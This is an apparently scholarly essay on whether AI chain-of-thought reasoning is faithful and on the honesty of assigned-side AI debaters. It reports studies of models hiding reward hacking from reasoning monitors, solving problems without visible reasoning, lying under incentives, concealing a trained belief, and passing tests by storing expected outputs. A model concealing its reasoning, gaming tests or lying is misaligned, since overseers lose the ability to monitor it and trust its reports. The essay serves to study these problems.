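A hint test covers only an influence that a researcher thought of in advance. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose a definition for any task. Let P be the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer. When reasoning is faithful, whatever in the prompt bears on the answer reaches it through the written reasoning, along the path P → C → A. When it is unfaithful, there is also a direct shortcut, P → A. The definition has three requirements:

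- Sufficiency: the reasoning settles the answer. H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the reasoning is known, is low.
- Completeness: the reasoning captures everything in the prompt that affects the answer. I(P; A | C), the further information that the prompt gives about the answer once the reasoning is known, is close to zero.
- Necessity: the model uses the reasoning, so changing C changes A.

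Suppose the prompt hints at option D, the reasoning argues for option B, and the model answers D. The reasoning is insufficient because a reader would expect B. It is also incomplete because knowing about the hint would have helped the reader predict D. Now suppose there is no hint, and the model argues for B and answers B, but would have answered B even with the argument scrambled. This reasoning fails only the requirement of necessity. Detecting that failure takes an experiment that changes the reasoning, because the transcript doesn't show it.

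The first two of the three requirements overlap, although Jia and colleagues describe all three as logically independent. I(P; A | C) cannot exceed H(A | C), so reasoning that completely settles the answer is automatically complete, whatever it leaves out. If the model with the trigonometry problem read its answer off the last line of its derivation, it met all three requirements. The derivation pointed to 4, the prompt added no further information about the answer, and a different last line would have given a different answer. Yet the hint had shaped the whole derivation without appearing in it. The definition detects influences that bypass the written reasoning but can miss those that shape it, such as an instruction to defend one side of a debate, which can affect every sentence of a speech.

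Jia and colleagues checked their measures on science questions where adding a hint changed the model's answer. Four larger models read the reasoning and judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3%. Two kinds of measure gave the same ranking. One estimated how well another model could predict the answer from the reasoning alone, and the other estimated how sensitive the answer was to small changes in the prompt and in the reasoning. A third measure, which compared the model's answers with and without access to its reasoning, gave the opposite ranking. The agreement is modest support for the first two kinds of measure, since a random ranking of two models would be correct half the time.

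They also tried to make models more faithful by changing the training step to favour the path through the written reasoning over the shortcut. In one task, the prompt included a Stanford professor's guess at the answer to an arithmetic problem, and the guess was right three quarters of the time. In another, a model asked to repair a program could pass the visible tests by storing the expected outputs, while its reasoning described a genuine repair. The new training made such shortcuts more visible in the reasoning, and in some settings made the models less likely to follow wrong hints. The models were small by current standards, with between 1 and 12 billion parameters.

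### Corrupting a step

Another way to test necessity is to damage the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut reasoning short and removed steps. In an example Barez and colleagues take from this work, a model wrote 144 = 12 × 12 while finding the square root of 144. When the researchers deleted that line, the model still answered 12.

How much the answer depends on the written reasoning varies with the difficulty of the question, as Jia and Mu (2026) found in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. The model could ignore the error, point it out and recover, or follow it to a wrong answer. For Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, the results were:

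| Questions | Usual accuracy | Altered step led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General and academic knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Harder reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The kind of error differed between rows. The researchers changed numbers and operations in school mathematics, but in the other two sets they inserted false statements, such as a confident assertion of a wrong answer. So they also tried false statements in school mathematics, which misled the model 6.5% of the time, and altered numbers in harder arithmetic, which misled it 64.5% of the time. They calculated that difficulty accounts for almost all of the variation they could explain. But the kind of error clearly mattered for harder arithmetic, because false statements misled the model there only about a fifth of the time.

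So on easy questions, the written reasoning had little effect on the answer. Jia and Mu see a dilemma for anyone who monitors reasoning, because on hard questions, where the text does matter, the model follows a bad step before a monitor can intervene. This problem with hard questions is less serious in a debate, where the judge reads everything before anyone acts on the answer. A critic who finds the error that led to a wrong answer has found a good reason to reject that answer.

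These tests have limits. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may never produce anything like the altered text on its own, so its answer may change because the text is strange, not because the step was important. Jia and Mu claim to measure only whether the text constrains the answer, not whether it describes the model's internal computation. Text can also help a model reach an answer even if its meaning doesn't contribute. In experiments by Pfau and colleagues, models that added rows of dots solved problems they had previously failed. A model could need the dots, so they would meet the necessity requirement without giving any reason for the answer.

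A study described in a Quanta Magazine essay found that 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps in leading open models had minimal effect on their answers to math questions. The researchers interviewed for the essay agreed that negative results about smaller open models may not hold for the newest commercial ones.

### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne and colleagues measured how useful an explanation is, rather than looking for failures. If an explanation describes how a model decides, it should help a reader predict the model's answers to similar questions. In one of their tasks, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model sees that answer and the description of another patient who differs in one or two respects. It predicts the first model's decision about the new patient, once without the explanation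 and once with it.

They express the benefit as a share of the greatest improvement possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it eliminates a third of the errors, so the gain is 10/30.

The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and moral dilemmas. Explanations raised the accuracy of predictions for every model, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to gains of 11% to 37%. The researchers drew the same conclusions when they used chains of thought in place of the explanations written for users. When other models explained the same answers, their explanations were less useful than the model's own, even when the other model was stronger, so models seem to have some information about themselves that an observer lacks.

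Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the answer wrong after reading them. For the most capable models, the figure was around 7%. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation of the same choice.

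Most of the misleading explanations don't seem to conceal a bias, although this one does. When models predicted people's incomes, explanations were more likely to mislead if the second person differed in education or occupation, while differences in sex or race had almost no effect. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features that matter most to a task.

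The results suggest that models' explanations help predict their behavior, but even the best explanations left almost two thirds of the prediction errors in place. Because the questions were all close variants of one another, the study does not show whether an explanation helps predict what a model will do in a very different situation, such as one where it could gain something by behaving badly.

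### The case against treating reasoning as an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning does not, by itself, explain how a model reached its answer. They count it as a faithful explanation only if its individual steps affect the answer, the answer depends on the reasoning as a whole, and the reasoning omits no critical cause. They usually also want the reasoning to be sound, but they relax this condition because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. They do not require the text to describe every internal computation.

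They suspect that the problem arises partly because a model processes information in many components at once, while a chain of thought is a single sequence of words. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku combined a rough estimate, of something near 36 plus something near 60, with a more exact calculation. When researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying, the method taught in school. If several internal routes lead to the same answer, removing one may not change the answer, which may be why the model could still give the square root of 144.

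Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, found further evidence of this gap in five small open models. They compared the internal concepts active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after reasoning. The two sets overlapped a good deal, and suppressing the shared concepts made the answer much less likely. But some of the concepts that affected the answer never appeared in the written reasoning, and the amount of overlap poorly predicted how much the shared concepts contributed.

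Barez and colleagues had a model classify 1,000 papers about written reasoning. In 217 of them, the main method or a safety argument depended on the reasoning being faithful. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers.

One objection is that a model cannot solve hard problems without the written steps, so the steps are part of the computation. Jia and Mu's results partly support this. Barez and colleagues accept that researchers should assess faithfulness task by task, and that even incomplete reasoning can help a monitor if it sometimes reveals a harmful plan. They argue against assuming that the text is faithful without checking.

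### People also misreport their reasons

Another objection is that nobody holds people to this standard. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents evidence that people often cannot report what caused their judgments. In one study, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position, and when the researchers asked whether it could have influenced them, nearly all said no. The models that Turpin and colleagues tested similarly didn't mention an option's letter when it led them to favour that option.

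Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their judgments by drawing on common beliefs about what would plausibly cause them, rather than by observing the actual cause. In their supporting experiments, people who had only heard a situation described gave much the same explanations as people who had been in it. By this test, the models in Mayne and colleagues' study did somewhat better than people, because a model's own explanations were more useful than those of outside models. The comparison is loose because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong about themselves, whereas Mayne and colleagues used ordinary variations in the data.

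Barez and colleagues give three reasons to expect more of models than of people. In important matters, people can check someone's account against documents and other evidence, but users often accept a model's reasoning without checking it. Training can also teach a model, deliberately or by accident, to keep its real reasons out of the text, which does not normally happen to people. Finally, researchers may inspect a model's internal states in ways that would be wrong or impossible with a person's thoughts.

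All three reasons concern written reasoning as evidence about the model, so they do not show that people should reject its arguments. Scientists and courts routinely accept arguments from people who may be mistaken about their own motives, because others can examine the evidence for those arguments.

### Training that rewards silence

An accident at Google shows how training can remove a model's real reasons from its text. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common.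 The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably taught the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, but Baker and colleagues had earlier found the same effect when they rewarded models for reasoning that looked innocent to a monitor.

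A debate's design could create this pressure. If the judge reads the debaters' private reasoning as well as their speeches, and rules against those whose reasoning looks dishonest, training on the verdicts will favour reasoning that looks honest. Developers who want to learn from the private reasoning therefore have to hide it from the judge whose verdict sets the reward.

Reasoning may become less revealing even without such pressure. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that some are weakening faster than expected. According to institute figures cited in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down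 any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models the institute had tested before could manage only problems that would take the student about six minutes.

Recent models are also better at leaving something out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result does not show how often models do it in ordinary use. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated the lack of this ability as reassuring.

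OpenAI has since looked for the causes. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) links better text prediction in pretraining, and some changes in model design, to the ability to solve problems without writing anything. Wang, Low and colleagues also find that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes, and they expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve. That expectation fits Jia and Mu's finding that the text matters most when a question is hard for the model, because a model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing anything needs to write out its reasoning on fewer questions.

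### What unfaithfulness costs a debate

A sound argument that the judge can check supports its conclusion equally well if it is unfaithful, meaning that the stated reasons did not produce the debater's answer. Suppose the critic in the tree-program debate had flagged the program as possibly buggy only because it resembled others that had failed, and had then derived the 2n − 1 bound to justify its objection. The bound would still show that the program was wrong. The formal guarantees for debate also do not depend on which reasons produced the answer.

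If a model's stated reasons did not produce its answer, the judge cannot use its argument to infer how the model will treat other cases. Suppose a model reviews drug trials, and argues in a debate that one trial is unreliable because it had only 20 patients. The judge checks the number, agrees that 20 is too few and rules for the model. If the model rejected the trial because of the small sample, it will probably object to the next trial with 20 patients as well. But it may have rejected the trial because of the company that paid for it, and mentioned the sample because judges find that convincing. Its argument about the first trial is just as good in that case, but it may not object to the next small trial if a company it favours paid for it.

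The judge's verdict was correct in both cases, and so was the reason for it. But a developer who read 100 such debates might wrongly conclude that the model cares about sample sizes or patients. Such a mistake would matter because Irving and colleagues proposed that developers could eventually skip the debate and ask a trained model for its answer. Developers would then depend on whatever produces the model's answers, with no opponent to raise an objection the model left out.

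Mayne and colleagues' results suggest that such inferences have some value, since explanations did help to predict answers to similar questions. But nobody had rewarded those models for convincing a judge. Training on verdicts favours whichever reasons win, so a debater's arguments may predict its behaviour less well. A safer method is to vary the case and ask again, as Mayne and colleagues did when they swapped the men and the women. In the drug example, a developer could keep the number of patients the same and change the company. That would test the model's behaviour without relying on its explanation.

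### Refuting the steps without refuting the answer

Unfaithful reasoning can also undermine a debate if the judge rules on the answer while the debaters argue about the steps. In pilot mathematics debates, Elasky and colleagues found that models reached right answers through nonsensical steps. The pattern persisted on new olympiad problems, which they used to test whether the models had memorized the answers. They give no rates, but say it was most obvious with Qwen models, and they describe the models as "laundering reasoning." Since the judge voted only on the final answer, a critic could refute a step without refuting the answer.

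How much a refuted step should lower the judge's confidence depends on how often right answers come with bad steps. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the answer is right change as follows:

odds after = odds before × (share of right answers with a bad step / share of wrong answers with a bad step)

Suppose a model answers 70% of problems correctly, and 90% of its wrong answers come with a bad step. If only 10% of its right answers come with one, finding a bad step lowers the probability that the answer is right from 70% to 21%. If 60% of its right answers do, the probability falls only to 61%, and a judge who rejects every solution with a bad step will reject more right answers than wrong ones. If bad steps are equally common among right and wrong answers, finding one leaves the probability at 70%.

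Jia and Mu's experiment suggests when each situation is likely. In school mathematics, altering a step almost never changed Gemma's answer, so an error in its working would be weak evidence about whether the answer was right. In the harder arithmetic, altering the numbers usually changed the answer. The researchers inserted these errors into correct solutions, and a model's own errors may affect its answers differently. Still, as models need their written steps less, critics may find more errors that don't affect the answer.

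Programs avoid this difficulty because the code is itself the answer. If the code fails on some input, it is wrong, however the model came to write it. The same is true of a proof when the task is to prove something. For mathematics problems with a numerical answer, Elasky and colleagues suggest grading the solution against a list of specific requirements that the judge could in principle check. An error in a required step would then count against the solution even if the final number was correct. A solver would need to write a valid derivation to get full marks, although it could still find the answer another way and write the derivation afterwards.

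## Arguing for a side the debater does not believe

A debater with an assigned side may have to defend an answer it would have rejected, whereas a solver that finds its answer one way and then writes a different derivation still accepts the answer it defends. Defending a rejected answer looks like lying, and debate as an oversight method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But most experiments have tested how well models defend wrong answers rather than answers they reject.

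### Lying and being wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* sets out a condition that a person lies only if she believes what she says is false. The condition does not require the statement to actually be false. A passer-by who sends a tourist the wrong way by mistake has not lied. If he wants to mislead her but is confused about the route, he may send her the right way, and his directions still meet this condition for a lie.

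A debater assigned the right answer may not believe it. Suppose two copies of a model debate questions with two possible answers, and the model alone would get 80% of them right. Experimenters assign one copy the right answer and the other the wrong one. In one debate out of five, the copy defending the right answer is arguing against its own view, while the copy defending the wrong answer is sincere. If the experimenters use the answer key to decide which copy is lying, they will pick the sincere one in those debates.

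Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tested single models and measured honesty separately from accuracy. They asked a model about a fact several times in neutral terms and took a consistent answer as its belief. They also gave it a task with a motive to say something else, and counted any statement that contradicted the belief as a lie. Ten well-known models of early 2025 lied in 27% to 63% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to be less honest.

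Their definition of lying also requires that the speaker intend to make the audience accept the statement as true. It is unclear whether a debater intends this when the judge knows that somebody else picked its side, or whether the norms for people who assert things apply to it.

### When a model counts as believing something

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for treating an internal state of a model as a belief. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree:

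- Accuracy: on settled questions that the model should know about, the state mostly matches the truth.
- Coherence: the state depends on what a sentence means, not how somebody words it, and the model does not hold both a claim and its negation.
- Uniformity: the model marks claims as true in the same way across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the state when it decides what to output.

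In a hypothetical example of a model using a belief, the model recommends an umbrella over a newspaper on a rainy day. Researchers then alter its internal state so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was using that belief.

None of the standards is enough alone. Azaria and Mitchell built probes, small programs that read a model's internal state, to tell true sentences from false ones. The probes were right more than 80% of the time on common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes were evidently detecting something that correlated with truth in the original sentences, rather than truth itself.

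Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because they doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs. An economist can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a model gains nothing by winning one. They also accept that models may have no internal states that meet the standards for belief.

Behaviour can still reveal what a model believes when it goes beyond stating a view. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained a model to believe that its user was a woman and to hide this. The model used the feminine forms when the user asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, but it denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The belief guided the translation, which is good evidence that the denial was a lie.

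Such clear cases are unusual. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that others had trained to have hidden behaviours, and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. They also warn that a model prompted to play a role may sincerely adopt a false belief. If so, asking a model for its view before a debate does not establish what it believes while defending an assigned side.

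Lie detectors cannot yet settle whether a debater believes the side it argues. Cooney and colleagues tested three that rely on a model's internal states or on the probabilities it gives to possible replies. These did well on models told to lie, but on models trained to lie, their typical accuracy was between 50% (chance) and 65%. A fourth detector, which read the models' written reasoning, reached 82%, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed what they believed.

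### Debates without an answer key

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) wanted to test lying in the sense that depends on what the speaker believes, so they collected 300 questions with no agreed answer. Of these, 250 were moral scenarios and 50 were questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. In one scenario, a client asks a personal trainer about his certifications, and the trainer must decide whether to claim more than he has.

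They asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each question five times and took each model's most frequent answer as its view. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model's answer changed, leaving 145 questions.

This procedure tests one part of coherence. The models' choices also followed stable patterns across 34 kinds of moral conflict, so their answers were not just quirks of a particular question. For example, they consistently put obeying the law before keeping a promise. But the procedure cannot test accuracy, because these questions have no settled answers, and the researchers did not look for internal states or test whether the models used them. The prompt also ruled out neutral replies, so a model with no view might still have given a stable answer. Carro and colleagues call their measure of belief relatively weak.

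The four models then debated one another on every question before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each debater gave three speeches of about 200 words and could not concede. In simultaneous debates, the debaters wrote their speeches for each round without seeing each other's, and both models defended both stances. In sequential debates, one model chose its stance, the other had to take the opposite, and the second speaker could read the first speaker's latest speech before replying.

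Before a model chose a side, the researchers described the judge to it as someone likely to disagree with its view. For instance, they told a model that put duty before revenge that the judge was a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. Models often chose the stance this judge would like, but they rarely abandoned their own view when the researchers left out the description. A debater's choice of side is therefore weaker evidence of what it believes when it knows what the judge thinks. In Kenton and colleagues' earlier chosen-side debates, the model answered the question without being told how its answer would be used.

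Speaking order mattered too. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker in sequential debates won far more often than chance would explain. The second speaker always spoke last, so the first speaker had no chance to refute its final speech.

All four models won more often when they defended their own view. The same was true in consultancy, whether the model chose its stance or the researchers assigned it.

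Yet the models seemed to write better arguments for the stance they rejected. GPT-5-chat compared each model's arguments for the two sides of a question, without being told which side the model favoured. It tended to rate the arguments against the model's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence.

Carro and colleagues conclude that the pattern of wins supports the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. To explain the ratings, they suggest that lying takes more effort and produces more elaborate stories, as it can in people. They say it is unclear how far this applies to AI systems.

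### Did the judge already agree?

The debaters may have won with their own views because the judge shared them. Carro and colleagues told the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to be objective and did not give it the personality they had described to the debaters. But the judge may well have its own opinion about whether a trainer should invent certifications, and Carro and colleagues did not measure that opinion.

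The study measured how often the judge picked the same stance when it judged a question repeatedly. Repeated coin tosses usually favour one side a little, so the last column of the table gives the average score a judge would get by tossing a coin.

| Format | Verdicts per question | Share going to the judge's usual choice | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
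| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

So the verdict depended much more on the stance than on who was defending it or what they said. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs substantially influenced the verdict.

Swapping sides makes the comparison between models fair, because every model gets the easy stances as well as the hard ones, but it does not remove the problem. For a given question, a model's own view is always the same stance. Suppose the judge ignores the speeches and always rules for the stance it already holds, and a debater shares the judge's opinion on 85% of questions. The debater will win 85% of the time when defending its own view and 15% when arguing against it, even if its beliefs have no effect on how well it argues.

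However, the judge's consistency does not prove this explanation. If all four debaters held the same view on most questions, the same stance would usually have the sincere advocate. That stance would also keep winning if sincerity made arguments more persuasive. Alternatively, the stance the models favoured may have had better reasons behind it. For example, it is easier to argue that a trainer should tell the truth about his certifications than that he should lie, whatever the debater believes.

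The description of the judge may also have disadvantaged insincere debaters. A model arguing against its own view might have tailored its speeches to a vindictive judge, and such appeals could easily fail with the actual judge.

The ratings of argument quality fit the idea that the judge had already decided. GPT-5-chat mostly gave higher ratings to arguments for views the models rejected, whereas it should have given them lower ratings if the models argued badly for those views. This is only suggestive, because GPT-5-chat rated arguments individually, and the qualities it rated may not be the ones that persuade Claude 3.5 Haiku.

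The experiment therefore does not show that insincerity made the debaters less persuasive. A better test would keep the question, stance and judge the same, and compare debaters who hold that stance with debaters who reject it. This requires questions on which the models disagree. Other researchers could look for such questions in the data that Carro and colleagues have published. Asking judges for their views before the debate would also help, as the same group did in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

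### When both debaters are sincere

Carro and colleagues also argue that a debater with the wrong answer could argue as effectively as its opponent if it sincerely believes that answer. They say this would undermine the central premise of debate.

If two copies of a model share a view and experimenters assign them opposite sides, one copy must argue against its view, so they cannot both be sincere. Both debaters can be sincere if they are different models, or if copies of one model reach different answers.

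Even then, a sincere debater can lose to evidence. Suppose a cyclist and a driver collide at a junction, and each honestly remembers having a green light and argues with equal confidence and eloquence. If a camera shows that the cyclist's light was red, the cyclist is wrong despite being sincere. Irving and colleagues base the premise on the difficulty of keeping a false story consistent with the facts, and someone who is honestly mistaken faces the same difficulty.

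Sincerity can even make a mistaken debater easier to refute. A cyclist who misremembers a red light as green will say it was green, and the judge can check that claim. A cyclist who knew the light was red might avoid mentioning it and talk about the driver's speed instead.

The argument is stronger when nobody can check the facts and the judge depends on the debaters' reluctance to lie. That reluctance may restrain a debater that knows it is wrong, but not one that is honestly mistaken. Without a camera at the junction, the judge might have no way to tell which of two sincere witnesses was right.

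### What a barrister may say

Courts have long relied on advocates who may not believe their own case. In England and Wales, the Bar Standards Board's *Code of Conduct* allows barristers to present a client's case even if they do not believe the client's account. Barristers must not make statements they know to be untrue or misleading, and they must tell the court about legal decisions that hurt their side.

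Barristers also may not offer a personal opinion on the facts or the law unless the court or the law calls for one. A similar rule published by the North Dakota Courts bars trial lawyers from stating a personal opinion on whether a cause is just or a witness is credible. Such rules make the barrister's speech an argument rather than testimony. The court has to assess the points the barrister raises, because it has not heard the barrister's own opinion.

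The English code also covers a client who confesses to the barrister but pleads not guilty. The barrister may still test the prosecution's witnesses and tell the jury that the evidence does not make them sure of guilt. But the barrister may not suggest that someone else committed the crime, or put forward an alibi.

A critic in an AI debate could follow the same rule by testing every step of a solution it believes to be correct and reporting any gap it finds, without inventing an error. A debater assigned a wrong answer would find this harder, because a judge who must choose between two answers will usually want a positive case for each, whereas a jury can acquit without deciding what happened. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, models told to defend wrong answers almost always resorted to false statements.

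Samuel Johnson defended insincere advocacy in a conversation with the lawyer James Boswell, recorded in Boswell's *Life of Johnson* (1791) and reprinted in Brenner's *Boswell on Johnson on Lawyering*. Johnson says that lawyers must not lie to a judge, but that they should not drop a case because their arguments seem weak to them. "An argument which does not convince yourself may convince the judge", he says, and if it does, the lawyer was wrong and the judge is right. He adds that a lawyer who feigns warmth deceives no one, because everybody knows that the client is paying for it.

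Johnson's defence assumes that the judge is better placed than the advocate to decide. In AI debate, the judge is usually the weaker party. If a strong model thinks an argument is bad and a weak judge finds it convincing, the model is more likely to be right. An insincere debater can still supply good arguments, but convincing the judge is weaker evidence that they are good.

### The devil's advocate and Mill's reply

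In *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill says it is not enough to learn opposing arguments from one's own teachers, who present them along with refutations. One has to hear them from people who believe them and do their utmost for them. He also criticises thinkers who hide their convictions, and whose arguments are "meant for their hearers, and are not those which have convinced themselves." When a debater defends an answer it rejects, its arguments are likewise meant for its hearers and are not ones that have convinced it.

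Mill argues that people need to meet the opposing case in its most persuasive form. A reward for winning gives a debater an incentive to present that case, whatever it believes, and the ratings in Carro and colleagues' experiment show no sign that models hold back when they argue against their own views. When an important truth has no real opponents, Mill himself says people should imagine some and give them "the strongest arguments which the most skilful devil's advocate can conjure up."

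The Catholic Church created the role of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested whether such role-play works as well as real dissent. In one experiment she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), people used computers to discuss compensation for an injury, and some of them met a dissenter who wanted a much larger award. The dissenter's arguments were the same whether participants thought the dissent was genuine or knew that the experimenter had requested it. Participants who thought it was genuine considered both sides, while those who knew it was requested mostly thought of further support for their own position.

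In the second experiment, groups discussed a management problem, and genuine dissent led people to propose more solutions and more creative ones. A devil's advocate had no such effect, even when she believed what she was arguing and everyone knew it, so the speaker's belief cannot explain the difference. The "genuine" dissenter was also an accomplice typing from a script, so the effect depended on participants thinking that nobody had asked her to disagree.

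Nemeth measured how widely people thought, not whether they reached the right answer, so the experiments do not show that assigned sides lead to worse verdicts. They do suggest a risk that human judges will dismiss a good argument because they know the debater was assigned a side. A judge who checks the argument is less likely to make this mistake, because the argument's soundness does not depend on who presents it.

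Mill thought that opponents matter less in mathematics, where all the argument is on one side. In morals and politics, he thought, three quarters of the case for a disputed opinion consists of rebutting what makes other opinions seem true. A devil's advocate has to work out what makes a view seem true without having been persuaded by it, and two copies of one model may miss the same things. On moral and political questions, developers might do better to include a model with different training, or arguments written by people who hold the view.

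## Whether a debater asserts anything

A barrister whose client has confessed may cast doubt on the prosecution's case but may not offer an alibi, because that would be a false claim about what happened. Philosophers call claiming that something is true "assertion". Whether debaters assert anything affects whether they can lie, and what a judge can expect of them when they say something the judge cannot check.

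A speaker can use a sentence without asserting it. In discussing the logician Gottlob Frege, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* notes that someone who asserts "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" has not asserted that it is raining. Asserting must therefore involve more than using the words, and philosophers disagree about what else it involves.

### Rules for asserting

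Timothy Williamson proposes the rule that one must assert only what one knows. The rule would explain why "How do you know that?" is a fair response to most assertions. It would also explain why it seems wrong to tell someone "Your ticket did not win" before seeing the lottery result, even when there are so many tickets that the statement is almost certainly true. The speaker still doesn't know that the ticket lost.

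Many philosophers find this too strict and propose other rules, which have problems of their own:

| Assert only what | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| you know | You read the correct time from a clock that, unknown to you, stopped days ago. You don't know the time, but your answer seems proper. |
| is true | You say you have a cat at home, with no way of knowing that thieves have just taken it. |
| you believe | You may assert a mere hunch. |
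| you have good reason to believe | The rule finds no fault with a false claim if you had good reason to believe it. |

Defenders of the stricter rules reply that the speakers with the clock and the cat broke a rule but had a good excuse.

Jennifer Lackey supports the rule about good reasons with the case of Stella, a teacher who believes in creationism but knows that the evidence favours evolution. Stella tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. This seems proper for a teacher to say, although she doesn't believe it. A debater that has to defend the right answer but rejects it may be in the same position, if the evidence available to it supports that answer. A debater assigned a wrong answer usually neither believes it nor has good evidence for it.

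If two debaters must defend incompatible answers, at least one answer is false. If both debaters assert their answers, at least one debater breaks the truth rule, and also the knowledge rule, because nobody can know a falsehood. So either this kind of debate requires misconduct or the debaters do not assert their answers.

Robert Brandom's account avoids this result because it concerns a speaker's obligations after asserting something. In his view, to assert a claim is to commit to defending it if challenged, and to license others to use it in their own reasoning and refer any challenge back to the speaker. Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* gives the example of someone who tells a friend that the sun is shining. If it isn't, the speaker owes the friend an apology or an excuse. Michael Rescorla goes further and holds that no rule governs when one may assert something. A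 speaker only has to defend or withdraw a claim when someone challenges it.

Two debaters can take on opposing commitments of this kind without misconduct, as long as they answer challenges and are free to withdraw their claims. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the debaters could not concede, and the critic of the tree program was instructed not to change its position. A judge learns nothing from a speaker still standing by a claim if the speaker was never allowed to withdraw it.

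### Speakers who have something to lose

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that an entity can make assertions only if it meets two requirements. Its outputs must have descriptive functions, meaning roughly that their job is to match the facts, as in Millikan's theory. The people or systems it interacts with must also be able to sanction it. Butlin and Viebahn conclude that a model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, and that a model fine-tuned for correctness may meet the first but fails the second.

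*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024) sets out the three conditions that Butlin and Viebahn place on sanctions: listeners must track the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can track a chatbot's reliability, and that training on human ratings may make some chatbots sensitive to people's assessments. But they deny that losing credibility is bad for current chatbots, because these systems have no interests.

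To show why interests matter, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. The thermometer responds to a record of its errors, but it is hard to believe that it asserts the temperature or that anyone can punish it. They suggest that a system would probably have interests only if it was conscious or cared about something in itself or its environment.

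Williams and Bayne agree that the thermometer asserts nothing, but they attribute this to its inability to defend a reading, explain it, or switch between stating facts and telling a story. If someone added these abilities, they say, it would be less obvious that the thermometer falls short of even rudimentary assertion. Their explanation weakens the example as evidence that the thermometer asserts nothing because it lacks interests. It doesn't show that interests are unnecessary for full assertion, and Williams and Bayne don't claim that they are.

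### The edge of assertion

Some writers already hold models to the same rules of assertion as people. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes a model that has no access to a calendar but tells its user that the meeting is at 3 PM. On this view, the model has asserted something and claimed to know it, so it has broken those rules.

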